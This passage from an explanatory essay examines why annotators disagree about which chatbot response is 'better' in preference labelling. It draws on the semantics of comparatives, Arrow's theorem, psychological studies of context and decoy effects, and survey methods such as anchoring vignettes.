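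The classification of "good" is also open to doubt. Solt's (2015) slides on the same experiment, *Multidimensionality, subjectivity and scales*, report a pilot study in which about two dozen people rated the acceptability of sentences such as "x is good in every respect" on a seven-point scale, where lower scores meant more acceptable. "Healthy", a standard example of a multidimensional adjective, averaged 1.58, "good" 2.54, "tasty" 3.67 and "tall" 4.25. On this test, "good" is more like a word with several nameable respects than "tasty" is. Labelling guidelines that ask for separate ratings of correctness, coherence and verbosity rest on a similar assumption. Solt also acknowledges that the main experiment gives no direct evidence for separating the two sources, so "better" may well involve both.

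### Better as what?

Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil* (1956) that "good" always needs a noun, even when the speaker leaves it out. A red car is both red and a car, and a person can see the colour from too far away to tell what the object is. "Good car" can't be divided into two separate claims this way, because nothing is simply good and also, separately, a car. Geach compared "good" with "big", since a big flea isn't something that is big and also a flea.

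The comparison with "big" has limits, though. With "big", the noun only moves the cut-off. People measure the size of fleas and elephants in the same way, so "bigger" works across kinds, and any elephant is bigger than any flea. With "good", the noun also indicates which qualities matter. Solt cites a similar point from the philosopher Richard Hare, who wrote in 1952 that the criteria for "good" vary with the kind of thing. A good strawberry may be large, red and juicy, but juiciness is not a criterion for a good car. For Hare, the core meaning of "good" stays constant because people always use the word to commend.

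"Better" has this dependence too. A butter knife is a worse knife than a scalpel but a better screwdriver, so someone told only that one is better than the other can reasonably ask whether that means a better knife or a better screwdriver.

The noun "response" in the labelling question does little to settle what "better" means. A car has a fairly definite purpose, while a response might serve as a quick answer on a phone, a set of revision notes or a draft email to a landlord. Extra detail can make revision notes better and a phone answer worse, so in the arithmetic above, length would have a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second. Two responses that are equally accurate and equally clear but differ in length could then be ranked in opposite orders for the two uses.

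Geach's argument most directly supports the idea that "better" depends on something unstated, but in his argument that something is a *kind* of thing, which isn't quite the same as a comparison class. Two annotators might agree that they are judging revision notes, and so agree on what matters, while one compares the response with a classmate's notes and the other with a published study guide. That difference should move only their cut-offs. In Solt's shirt example, too, the judgment depends more on what someone will use the shirts for than on which other shirts are around. A disagreement about "better" could therefore come from different ideas of the response's purpose, even if the annotators share a comparison class in the narrow sense. If developers add "compared with typical chatbot answers" to the labelling question, the judgments might change very little, while adding "as revision notes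 for a 15-year-old" might change them a lot.

### Is there a correct way to combine dimensions?

Even if annotators agree on the purpose and the relevant dimensions, they still have to combine the dimensions, and there might be only one reasonable way to do it. D'Ambrosio and Hedden examine this with tools from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many voters' preferences into a group ranking. They treat the dimensions as the voters.

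Counting dimensions seems like a fair method until there are three responses. Suppose they rank as follows, from best to worst:

| Dimension | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose response A beats response B on accuracy and brevity, B beats response C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. An annotator who always chose the response that wins on more dimensions would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A Bradley-Terry reward model could not reproduce all three choices, because it gives each response a single score r and would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

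The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes far beyond counting. Adapted to dimensions, his theorem shows that with three or more items, no method of combining a finite number of dimensions can meet all of these conditions:

1. The method uses only the order of the items on each dimension. It ignores the size of the gaps and can't compare a gap in accuracy with a gap in clarity.
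2. It produces a complete ranking with no cycles.
3. It works for any possible combination of scores.
4. If A beats B on every dimension, A beats B overall.
5. The ranking of A and B depends only on how A and B score, and not on any third item.
6. No single dimension always decides the result.

If all six conditions applied to "better", nothing could be better than anything else overall, only better in some respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible, because people often use words like "better" for overall comparisons. At least one condition must be dropped, and most of the alternatives are unattractive.

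Counting dimensions means accepting cycles. Another option is to give up completeness and say that A is at least as good as B only if it does at least as well on every dimension. Then an annotator who has to choose between two responses with a real trade-off is answering a question that has no answer. Mathematicians have shown that each of these methods is the only one that meets a certain further set of conditions, but both sets include treating all dimensions equally. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject that requirement because dimensions such as accuracy and brevity, unlike voters, don't deserve equal treatment.

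One could also compare responses on a single dimension and use the others only to break ties. If annotators treated the order in NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines as a strict order of priority, the slightest advantage in instruction following would outweigh any difference in accuracy. A developer could stipulate this rule, and it would settle nearly every pair, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that most ordinary adjectives work this way.

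They prefer to drop the first condition or the second. If the size of a gap counts, and gaps on different dimensions are comparable, a weighted sum like the one in the accuracy and clarity example meets all the other conditions. For dimensions with a true zero, such as length and mass, one can instead raise each measurement to a power and multiply the results.

Neither method determines which weights to use. For the weighted sum, someone also has to decide how many points of clarity are worth one point of accuracy, and social choice theory doesn't provide that number. Infinitely many combinations of weights therefore remain possible. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that many comparatives are probably vague in a way that "taller" isn't. Context rules out some sets of weights but usually leaves more than one, and when the remaining sets rank a pair differently, it is indeterminate which item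 is better.

They illustrate this with health. Bill has excellent muscles and joints but a mediocre heart. They compare him with a long series of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse muscles and joints than Bill, and each with a slightly fitter heart than the one before. The first Suzy is clearly less healthy than Bill and the last is clearly at least as healthy, but there is no obvious point in the series where the answer changes. An annotator would have the same difficulty comparing one accurate response with a series of rivals, each slightly clearer than the one before.

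This offers another explanation of Solt's results. D'Ambrosio and Hedden hold that a dispute over a comparative can look like a matter of opinion because speakers can settle on different weights without any obvious error. If they are right about "better", a developer could in principle resolve much of the disagreement between annotators by choosing the weights and stating them. Some pairs would have no correct label until the developer did so.

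### Could the comparison class set the weights?

So far, the comparison class in the narrow sense has played no part in reversing a comparative. The closest example in D'Ambrosio and Hedden concerns the word "athletic". Agility might matter less than speed and endurance for horses, but more for basketball players. A horse and a player with identical scores on all three dimensions could then differ in overall athleticism. D'Ambrosio and Hedden raise this only as a possibility, and note that one could exclude it by requiring that things equal on every dimension also be equal overall.

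An invented example shows how a comparison class might do the same for responses. Suppose annotators judge a lead on some dimension by how unusual it would be within the class. A 10-point lead in accuracy then seems large if the answers in the class all lie within a few points of one another, and small if they vary widely. Leads on different dimensions can be compared by dividing each one by the spread of its dimension in the class (the standard deviation, for instance).

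Suppose answer A leads by 10 points on accuracy and answer B leads by 15 on clarity. One annotator has experts' answers in mind, which are nearly all accurate but vary a lot in clarity. Another has ordinary chatbot answers in mind, which in this example are fairly similar in clarity but vary in accuracy.

| Comparison class | Spread in accuracy | Spread in clarity | A's lead, rescaled | B's lead, rescaled | Better response |
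|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers | 5 | 15 | 10 / 5 = 2 | 15 / 15 = 1 | A |
| Chatbot answers | 20 | 10 | 10 / 20 = 0.5 | 15 / 10 = 1.5 | B |

The responses and their scores are identical in both rows. Changing the comparison class works like changing the weights. The first annotator effectively gives accuracy 75% of the weight and the second gives it 33%, and A wins only if accuracy gets more than 60%.

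This illustrates how a comparison class *could* reverse a comparative, but it is not established semantics. Neither Kennedy's account nor Klein's involves dividing by the spread, although there is some experimental evidence that people's weights follow the range of options in front of them. The rule also conflicts with Arrow's fifth condition if the experts' answers are among the items being ranked, because adding or removing some of them can then reverse the order of A and B, which the condition forbids. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this condition fairly plausible, though less so than the fourth. One way to avoid the conflict is to treat the class as background that fixes the weights before any ranking begins.

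More seriously, the opposite rule is just as easy to defend. An annotator who knows that chatbots are often wrong might therefore care more about accuracy among chatbots and less among experts, who can generally be trusted. Multiplying each lead by the spread instead of dividing by it gives B for the experts' class (50 against 225) and A for the chatbot class (200 against 150), which reverses both labels.

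## How surrounding options change judgments of quality

Experiments can test whether a comparison class can change how much accuracy counts relative to clarity. Psychologists have run many experiments that vary what people see, or have in mind, while they judge something. Some of the effects they found are standard shifts, which change ratings but not rankings, and others are weight shifts, which can reverse a choice. The participants judged things like job applicants, gambles and bottles of olive oil, so applying the results to annotators involves some guesswork.

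### Shifting standards

People mostly compare a person's height with that of others of the same sex, so they may call a woman tall and a slightly taller man average. The psychologist Monica Biernat thinks stereotypes work the same way. In an example from Biernat Lab's *Stereotyping and Social Judgment*, people expect women to be less aggressive, so they may judge a woman more aggressive than a man who behaves much the same.

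If this is right, the effect of a stereotype should depend on the scale. On a scale from "poor" to "excellent", judges can adjust what each word means to fit the group. A summary of the research project in the grants database Grantome calls such scales "slippery". Judges can't adjust the meaning of inches, dollars or test scores, which is the same for everyone.

In *Shifting Standards and Stereotype-Based Judgments*, Biernat and Manis (1994) tested the idea in four studies of gender and race stereotypes, such as the belief that men are more competent than women. These expectations showed up when people answered in fixed units but tended not to when they gave verbal ratings. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a case in which evaluators rated a woman applying for a chief-of-staff job as more competent than a man but thought her objectively less skilled.

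The ranking of the two applicants reversed between the scales. Shifting a standard can't reverse a ranking when both applicants are judged against it, but here each was judged against a different one. The same could happen with chatbot responses. An annotator might give a short answer 4 out of 5 because it is good for a short answer, and a long one 3 out of 5 because it is mediocre for an essay, but still prefer the long one if asked to choose. A developer who derived a preference from the two ratings would record the opposite.

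Different standards are sometimes legitimate, as SPSP points out, since nobody should grade second-graders and college students alike. In pairwise training, annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so using different standards for different prompts would do no harm, but using different standards for two responses to the same prompt would cause problems.

### Range and rank

Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed from the 1960s, describes how an item's rating depends on the items around it. It combines how far up the item lies between the worst and the best with the share of the other items that it beats. In simplified form,

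rating = a × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) + (1 − a) × share of other items below x

where x is the item's quality and a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of range relative to rank. The result runs from 0 to 1 and can be stretched to fit any scale.

Suppose an annotator sees a response of quality 6 among five others, and range and rank count equally (a = 0.5). These numbers are invented:

| Qualities in the set | Position in range | Share beaten | Rating from 1 to 5 |
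|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5, **6**, 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 2, **6**, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, **6**, 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The same response gets a rating from 2.4 to 4.2, depending on the other responses in the set. But both parts of the formula rise with quality, so within any one set, a better response never gets a lower rating than a worse one. The theory therefore describes a shift in the standard. This shift can still change how far apart two ratings are, which matters if developers use the strength of a preference in training.

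Five experiments in *How are personality judgments made?* (2012) support both parts of the theory. Participants rated the same person's personality differently depending on how that person's behaviour ranked within a group and where it fell in the group's range. This happened on a seven-point scale, in a two-way choice and in a task where participants allocated 990 points, so a finer scale doesn't seem to remove the effect. In simulated workplaces, context also changed whom participants hired and what bonuses they awarded.

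Psychologists still debate the exact formula. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) compared it with five other theories by varying what other people earned for the same work.

Even a little information about the range can have a large effect. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, asked 294 students to rate the potential of Jane, a foreign university applicant who had taken an exam that the students didn't know. Each student saw one of four scores. Some students learned nothing else about the exam, some learned that the average was 1,250, and the rest learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. Their mean ratings, from 0 to 10, were:

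| What students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The range | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

The best possible score earned Jane only 0.71 points more than the worst when students had no context, but 5.26 points more when they knew the range of scores. Students who knew only the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it.

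### When the range changes the trade-off

Most options differ in more than one quality. If people judge each quality relative to its own range, widening the range of one quality makes a given difference in it count for less. A shift in the standard for judging one quality then changes how much weight that quality gets in the overall judgment.

The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke found such an effect in 1994, even for something as concrete as an apartment's distance from campus. A given difference had more influence when the options covered a narrower range. For instance, an extra kilometre would count for more if every apartment lay within two kilometres of campus than if they were spread over twenty. This supports the rule in the earlier example, that annotators divide each response's lead by the spread in their comparison class rather than multiply by it.

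Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, describes a related result by the decision researcher Gregory Fischer. Participants judged how important vacation days were compared with salary in a choice of jobs. They gave vacation days no more importance when the number ranged from 5 to 25 than when it ranged from 10 to 20, so their answers implied that each day was worth half as much salary when the range was twice as wide.

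Other experiments found little or no effect. In 1991, Baron and Jane Beattie reported that the range made no difference to the trade-off for several pairs of attributes. The exceptions were mainly attributes whose numbers had no clear connection to people's goals, such as exam grades. In studies of hypothetical car purchases, John Lynch and colleagues also found mostly no range effects, except in one study with novice buyers.

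Baron could not fully explain the conflict but identified one complication. Experimenters who widen a range usually raise its maximum too, and people also react to sheer size. In a well-known example, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 jacket. Baron tested this with 53 people who imagined buying a CD player for around $100 or a television for around $300. They said how much extra they would pay to save travel time, or how long they would travel to save money. In all four pairs of matching questions, their answers implied that an hour was worth 1.8 to 2 times as much when buying the television. For example, when asked about cutting a 90-minute trip to 30 minutes, they valued the hour saved at about $16 with a $90 CD player and about $29 with a $270 television.

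Part of the apparent range effect may therefore be a magnitude effect. Either way, the weights change for reasons unrelated to how much people value time or money. Similarly, an annotator might mind an extra factual error less in a pair of long responses than in a pair of short ones.

Annotators may be especially prone to range effects. Clarity and helpfulness have no natural units, so a "7 for clarity" is more like an exam grade than a distance in kilometres. New annotators, like first-time car buyers, may also have little sense of the usual range. Both comparisons are speculative, but they suggest that Beattie and Baron's mostly negative results are weaker evidence against range effects in labelling than they first appear.

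### Side by side or one at a time

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one a slightly higher salary, $33,200 against $31,200. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more, $32,700 against $26,800.

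Hsee's explanation is that the students knew what a good grade average was but not whether 10 KY programs was a lot. An attribute that is hard to judge has little influence when people see one option alone, just as Jane's exam score had little influence on students who knew nothing about the exam. When people see 10 next to 70, they can judge the number. Experience then counts for more relative to grades, which is a weight shift, and the preference can reverse.

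A further experiment tested this explanation directly. Hsee asked 202 students what they would pay for CD players. One player held 5 discs and had a sound distortion of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs but had a distortion of 0.01%. Hsee told all the students that lower distortion meant better sound and, in half the conditions, also gave the usual range of distortion, from 0.002% to 0.012%.

| Information and presentation | Better-sounding player | Larger player |
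|---|---|---|
| No range, side by side | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one at a time | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one at a time | $222 | $177 |

Students who were not given the range of distortion figures preferred different players depending on whether they judged the two together or separately. Students who were given the range valued the better-sounding player more in both formats, because they could tell whether a distortion figure was good without comparing it to a second player's.

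People judging one option at a time can even value a smaller set above a larger one that includes it. Hsee (1998) found that people rated a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware above a set containing the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the sets together. Similarly, annotators rating responses alone might score a long response below a shorter one, even if the long one contains everything in the shorter one plus several useful points and a couple of mistakes. The analogy is imperfect because a reader may not notice a false claim and so can't discard it as a buyer would a broken plate.

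Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, mostly replicated the 1998 experiments. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a summary of a conference talk on the replication, gives results from 403 participants. In separate evaluations, the preference for less was 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations in three studies, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. There was weaker evidence for the more intuitive result, that people prefer more when they see both options.

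Pairwise comparison helps annotators notice what they would otherwise miss, but chatbot users usually read only one response. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people who see options together can exaggerate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one. In a later replication, people who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 did overestimate the difference in happiness, but the bias didn't appear for differences in kind. An annotator might likewise reward one response for being twice as long as the other, even though a user who saw either alone would hardly care about its length.

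Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether judging options separately or side by side is reliable. For reward modeling, the answer probably depends on the quality in question. A missing safety warning matters to users whether or not they notice its absence, so annotators should see a response that includes it. But an extra paragraph of background may matter only when someone compares the responses.

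Annotators also rarely judge a response in complete isolation. Hsee and colleagues (1999) note that people who rate options one after another may compare each option with earlier ones they remember. An annotator rating their two-hundredth response of the week is therefore doing something between separate and joint evaluation.

### Adding a third option

Real choices often involve more than two options, and a third can change the result. In two of the experiments in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), a third option altered the reversal between joint and separate evaluation. The best-known case is the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982. Adding a decoy, an option similar to one of the existing two but worse, makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles, though hardly anyone chooses the decoy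 itself.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered 507 people a choice between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the $516 gamble in both probability and payoff. The decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. But when the researchers showed the probabilities as shaded areas on a wheel instead of numbers, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

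The range may again explain the effect, since the decoy stretches the range of probabilities from 45 points to 50 and so makes the safer gamble's advantage look a little smaller. But the range can't fully explain it. In a second experiment with 791 people, the options were a 73% chance of $12, a 28% chance of $33 and, as the decoy, a 28% chance of $30. This decoy extends neither the range of probabilities nor the range of prizes, yet it raised the share of people choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37% when they saw numbers. It adds another level of prize money, which might draw attention to prizes.

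People may also compare how much of one attribute they must give up to gain more of another. Suppose one car does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, a second does 35 and costs $35,000, and a third does 36 and costs $42,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 when moving from the first car to the second, but $7,000 when moving from the second to the third, so the second car looks like a bargain. People can't do this calculation for the tone of a paragraph because tone isn't measured in units.

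Or the decoy may make the option it resembles look good because that option clearly beats it. This would make one option more appealing without changing the weights or a standard shared by all the options. On any of these explanations, the effect violates Arrow's fifth condition, that the ranking of two items should not depend on a third.

For labelling, it matters more whether the effect occurs outside tables of numbers. Frederick and colleagues ran 19 studies with options such as fruit, hotel rooms, popcorn and films, and found no attraction effect in any of them. In one, adding a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water reduced the share choosing the ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%. They also repeated an earlier experiment that had described products with both numbers and words. The effect appeared with the original materials but vanished when they removed the numbers. The words-only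 version is the closest any of these studies comes to chatbot responses. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, also found no effect when people chose between films.

But decoys can shift choices even when the options aren't described with numbers. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed about 1,500 people pictures of a large, expensive bottle of olive oil and a small, cheap one. Adding a partly full large bottle raised the share choosing the full large bottle from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a partly full small bottle raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. When the options differed in qualities such as colour, which people don't perceive as amounts, decoys instead reduced the share choosing the options they resembled.

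Text has both kinds of quality. Annotators can see at a glance that one response is longer than another or lists more examples, but they can't perceive friendliness or originality as an amount. If Brendl and colleagues' distinction applies to text, a decoy should help a response most when the decoy falls short of it on something like length.

### Predictions for annotators

The table below applies each mechanism to three ways of collecting labels. These are predictions from the experiments above, not findings about annotators.

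| Mechanism | Two responses side by side | Four responses on sliders | One response alone after a run of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting standards | Same winner, unless annotators hold the two to different standards | Scores may reward a response for being good of its type | Same risk as with sliders, with no direct comparison to correct it |
| Range and rank | Same winner, but possibly a stronger or weaker preference | Each score depends on the other three, but the order stays the same | Higher rating after weak responses, lower after strong ones |
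| Attribute ranges | Winner can change if recent pairs varied widely in one quality | An outlier on one quality makes that quality count less | Qualities that varied widely in the run count less |
| Joint and separate evaluation | Qualities that are hard to judge alone count more | Same as for a pair | Those qualities count less, especially for new annotators |
| Attraction effect | None, as there is no third response | A similar but worse response may help the one it resembles, though probably not much in text | None |

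When people compare two responses, reversals most likely occur because qualities that are hard to judge alone gain weight. Completeness is a plausible example. Someone reading one answer about a drug's side effects will notice typos but may not notice that the answer leaves out a serious side effect. The omission is obvious next to an answer that includes it. Completeness should therefore influence choices more than it influences separate ratings, which is one possible reason the two can disagree in preference data.

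The other responses can affect judgments more when annotators use sliders. In the earlier example, A leads by 10 points on accuracy and B by 15 on clarity. If annotators divide each lead by the range of scores on the screen, the winner depends on the other two responses. If one of them is almost unreadable, clarity might span 45 points while accuracy spans only 10. A's lead then covers the whole accuracy range and B's only a third of the clarity range, so A wins. If that response is readable but badly wrong, accuracy might span 50 points and clarity 15. A's lead then covers only a fifth of its range while B's covers all of its range, so B wins. With only A and B on the screen, each lead would cover its whole range and the rule would give a tie, so annotators would have to judge the range from something else, such as earlier pairs.

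How earlier responses affect the rating of a later one is less certain than the table suggests. Comparison usually produces contrast, in which a response looks better after weak ones. *Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a runner who looks fast in a pedestrian zone and slow in an athletic competition. But it also describes theories in which judgments shift towards a standard that is only moderately different from the thing being judged. A good response might then be rated slightly higher after slightly better ones and lower after superb ones. A meta-analysis cited in the paper found mostly contrast and little sign of this opposite effect, although it didn't separate moderate standards from extreme ones.

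The weight annotators give to each quality may also drift as they gain experience. At first they don't know how much responses vary in qualities such as depth of explanation, so fluency and formatting should dominate their ratings. After a few hundred responses, they know roughly how deep an explanation can be, and depth should start to count for more. The same annotator could then rank two responses differently in the first week and the fifth, even if their taste hasn't changed.

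## Telling a shifted standard from taste, error and absent preference

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet. One response says in two sentences to blot the wine with a clean cloth without rubbing, then dab on cold water and blot again. The other runs to 400 words and covers fresh and dried stains, wool and synthetic carpets, and when to call a professional. Both are correct. One annotator prefers the short response and another prefers the long one.

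Different comparison classes could be behind this, by changing either the annotators' standards or their weights, but so could more ordinary causes. There are six main candidates:

1. Standard shift: the annotators differ over how good a response has to be, which can change their ratings but not, on its own, their choices.
2. Weight shift: one annotator has just read a run of padded answers, and brevity now counts for more.
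3. Taste: one annotator likes short answers and always has.
4. A different reading of the prompt: one annotator pictures someone standing over a fresh spill, and the other pictures a tenant who has found an old stain.
5. Inattention: one annotator skimmed both responses and picked the longer one.
6. No preference: one annotator thinks both are fine but has to pick something.

The right response to annotator disagreement depends on its cause. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers might personalise models if annotators have different values, but should fix the question if annotators interpret it differently.

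### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Same pair shown again | Ratings and choices | Different surrounding responses | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard shift | Choice repeats, ratings may drift | Annotators' ratings differ but their choices agree | Ratings move, choices don't | Ratings may converge, choices stay the same |
| Weight shift | Answer may change if the surroundings have | The two can conflict, as in joint and separate evaluation | Choices move in a predictable direction | Choices converge |
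| Taste | Same answer | The two agree | No change | Annotators still disagree |
| Different reading of the prompt | Usually the same answer | The two agree | Little change | Choices converge |
| Inattention | Answer varies at random or follows a shortcut such as length | The two are only weakly related | No consistent change | No change |
| No preference | Answer varies at random | Ratings are equal and choices arbitrary | No consistent change | May create a preference |

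A retest can mislead if the surrounding items stay the same. An annotator who sees the wine pair after another run of padded answers may well repeat the first choice, which would make a weight shift look like taste. Taste should also show up across prompts. Someone who likes short answers will also choose them for recipes and tax questions, but someone who only pictured a fresh spill has no reason to.

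Inattention and the lack of a preference look alike on the wine pair, but they can be told apart on pairs with an obvious winner, which a careful annotator will get right even with no view on wine stains. Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that inconsistent labels are just careless by reporting that inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and answered consistently on unambiguous items.

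### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers have argued since the 1960s about non-attitudes, the answers people give to questions on which they have no real opinion. The classic source, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers changed. Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote Converse's conclusion that large parts of the electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that political elites had fought over for years. On this view, these people choose almost at random from the options the interviewer offers.

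A third interview helps to distinguish a change of mind from a random answer, which is hard to do with only two. Converse supposed that everyone either had a fixed opinion or answered at random. Anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must then have been answering at random, so their 1958 answers should not help predict their 1960 answers. The data fitted this model almost perfectly for a question about electric power and housing. The fit was looser for other questions, so some people may have really changed their minds on those.

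The same check would work for preference labels. Researchers could show annotators the wine pair three times, some weeks apart, and look at those who changed their choice between the first and second showings. If these annotators split evenly between the two responses the third time, they probably have no preference. If most stick with their new choice, something has changed for them, perhaps how much they value brevity.

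Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, blamed inconsistent survey answers on the questions instead. Achen modeled vagueness in both the question and the answer options, and found that it accounted for nearly all of the inconsistency in the main earlier study. "Which response is better?" is also vague, so annotators who change their answers may have stable preferences that the question fails to measure. But vagueness probably doesn't explain all of the inconsistency in political answers. Answers to a single question about party identification are as stable as scores on scales built from 25 questions, which is hard to explain if random error in individual questions causes most of the inconsistency.

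Ghafouri and colleagues take a third view from the political scientist John Zaller, that people hold many considerations at once and answer from whichever come to mind. An annotator might think of wine soaking into the carpet on Monday and of delicate wool on Thursday, and have a sensible reason for choosing differently each time. Ghafouri and colleagues call the result a constructed preference. Of the inconsistent repeat ratings they examined, they classified about a third as constructed preferences and over half as non-attitudes. They think training on constructed preferences is sometimes defensible, because someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

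If the surrounding responses changed how much weight a rater gave to different qualities, the resulting preference would also be constructed. But an experimenter can control those responses and predict which way the choice will move, which isn't possible with a coin toss.

### Different users of the same scale

Researchers can look for annotators who each apply their own idea of "better" consistently by testing for measurement invariance, which holds when people in the same position give the same answers whichever group they belong to. A question that fails this test shows differential item functioning. In educational testing, where the term comes from, this means that equally able students from different groups have unequal chances of getting a question right.

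The resulting errors can be large. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. Kerala has the highest longevity of any Indian state and the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar has low longevity, poor medical facilities and some of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans report even more illness than Keralans. Judged by these reports alone, Bihar would be the healthiest of the three. An annotator who knows a subject well might similarly find more fault with a good response than a novice finds with a bad one.

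To look for differential item functioning in preference labels, researchers need to compare similar annotators. They could match annotators who agree in their ratings of each response's accuracy and clarity. If the matched annotators still prefer different responses, they probably weigh those qualities differently or disagree about a quality they weren't asked to rate.

King and colleagues' own method measures differences in scale use directly. Respondents say how much influence they have over the government, on a five-point scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". They then use the same scale to rate several fictional people, described in short anchoring vignettes. All of them lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.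 Since everyone reads the same descriptions, differences in the ratings should reflect differences in how respondents use the scale.

To use this idea for labels, developers could ask annotators to rate two fixed responses, one weak and one strong, along with the target response. Let y be the rating of the target, z₁ the rating of the weak anchor and z₂ the rating of the strong one. In a simplified version of King and colleagues' model, the corrected score is

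(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

This puts the weak anchor at 0 and the strong one at 1. Here are three invented annotators:

| Annotator | Weak anchor | Target | Strong anchor | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 5 | (4 − 2) / (5 − 2) = 0.67 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 | (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.67 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 4 | (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33 |

Three annotators give the target raw ratings of 4, 3 and 2. After correction, the first two agree, so only their standards differed. The third still rates the target lower, so that annotator does think less of it.

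The formula assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. King and colleagues also offer a safer method that uses only order. With two anchors, a target scores 1 if it is below the weak anchor, 2 if level with it, 3 if between the two, 4 if level with the strong anchor and 5 if above it. The target would score 3 for all three annotators, so the method needs more anchors to tell the annotators apart. King and colleagues usually use five to seven.

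The vignettes were tried on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed the order, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes. No independent measure of influence was available to check this, but the corrected order is much easier to believe.

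### When anchors fail

The method assumes that people use the scale for the fictional cases as they use it for themselves (response consistency), and that they all understand each vignette in the same way, apart from random error (vignette equivalence). *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Neither held in comparisons between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some of them. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of quality of life, meeting one assumption can also make the other harder to meet. A detailed description helps everyone picture the same patient, but it may also make the patient less like the respondents, who may then judge the patient differently from how they judge themselves. Hu,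 Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, propose using pictures, partly because text vignettes often violate the assumptions.

Response consistency should be less of a problem for annotators, because they would be rating chatbot responses in both cases and never themselves. Vignette equivalence looks harder to achieve. King and colleagues assume that everyone sees the vignettes as lying on a single dimension. That is optimistic even for political influence, where only about 35% of respondents put all five vignettes in the intended order, counting ties as correct. Chatbot responses differ in accuracy, clarity, length and much else, so annotators may well disagree about which anchor is stronger.

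One way around this is to make all the anchors from a single response by adding increasingly serious errors. Annotators should then agree on the order, and differences in their ratings would mostly reflect their standards. But anchors like these can't correct a weight shift, because ratings of them don't show how an annotator trades accuracy against clarity.

### The case for a shared scale

Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, argues that people interpret rating scales in much the same way without any correction. Someone rating their happiness from 0 to 10 wants to be understood but can't agree with the other respondents on what the numbers mean. Plant compares this to a puzzle the economist Thomas Schelling gave students, who had to choose where and when to meet a stranger in New York without communicating. The most common answer was noon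 at Grand Central Station, which each person could expect the other to think of. Plant thinks the natural equivalent for happiness is to let 0 and 10 stand for the least and most happy that people actually get, with even steps in between. If everyone does this, a 7 means the same level of happiness whoever gives it.

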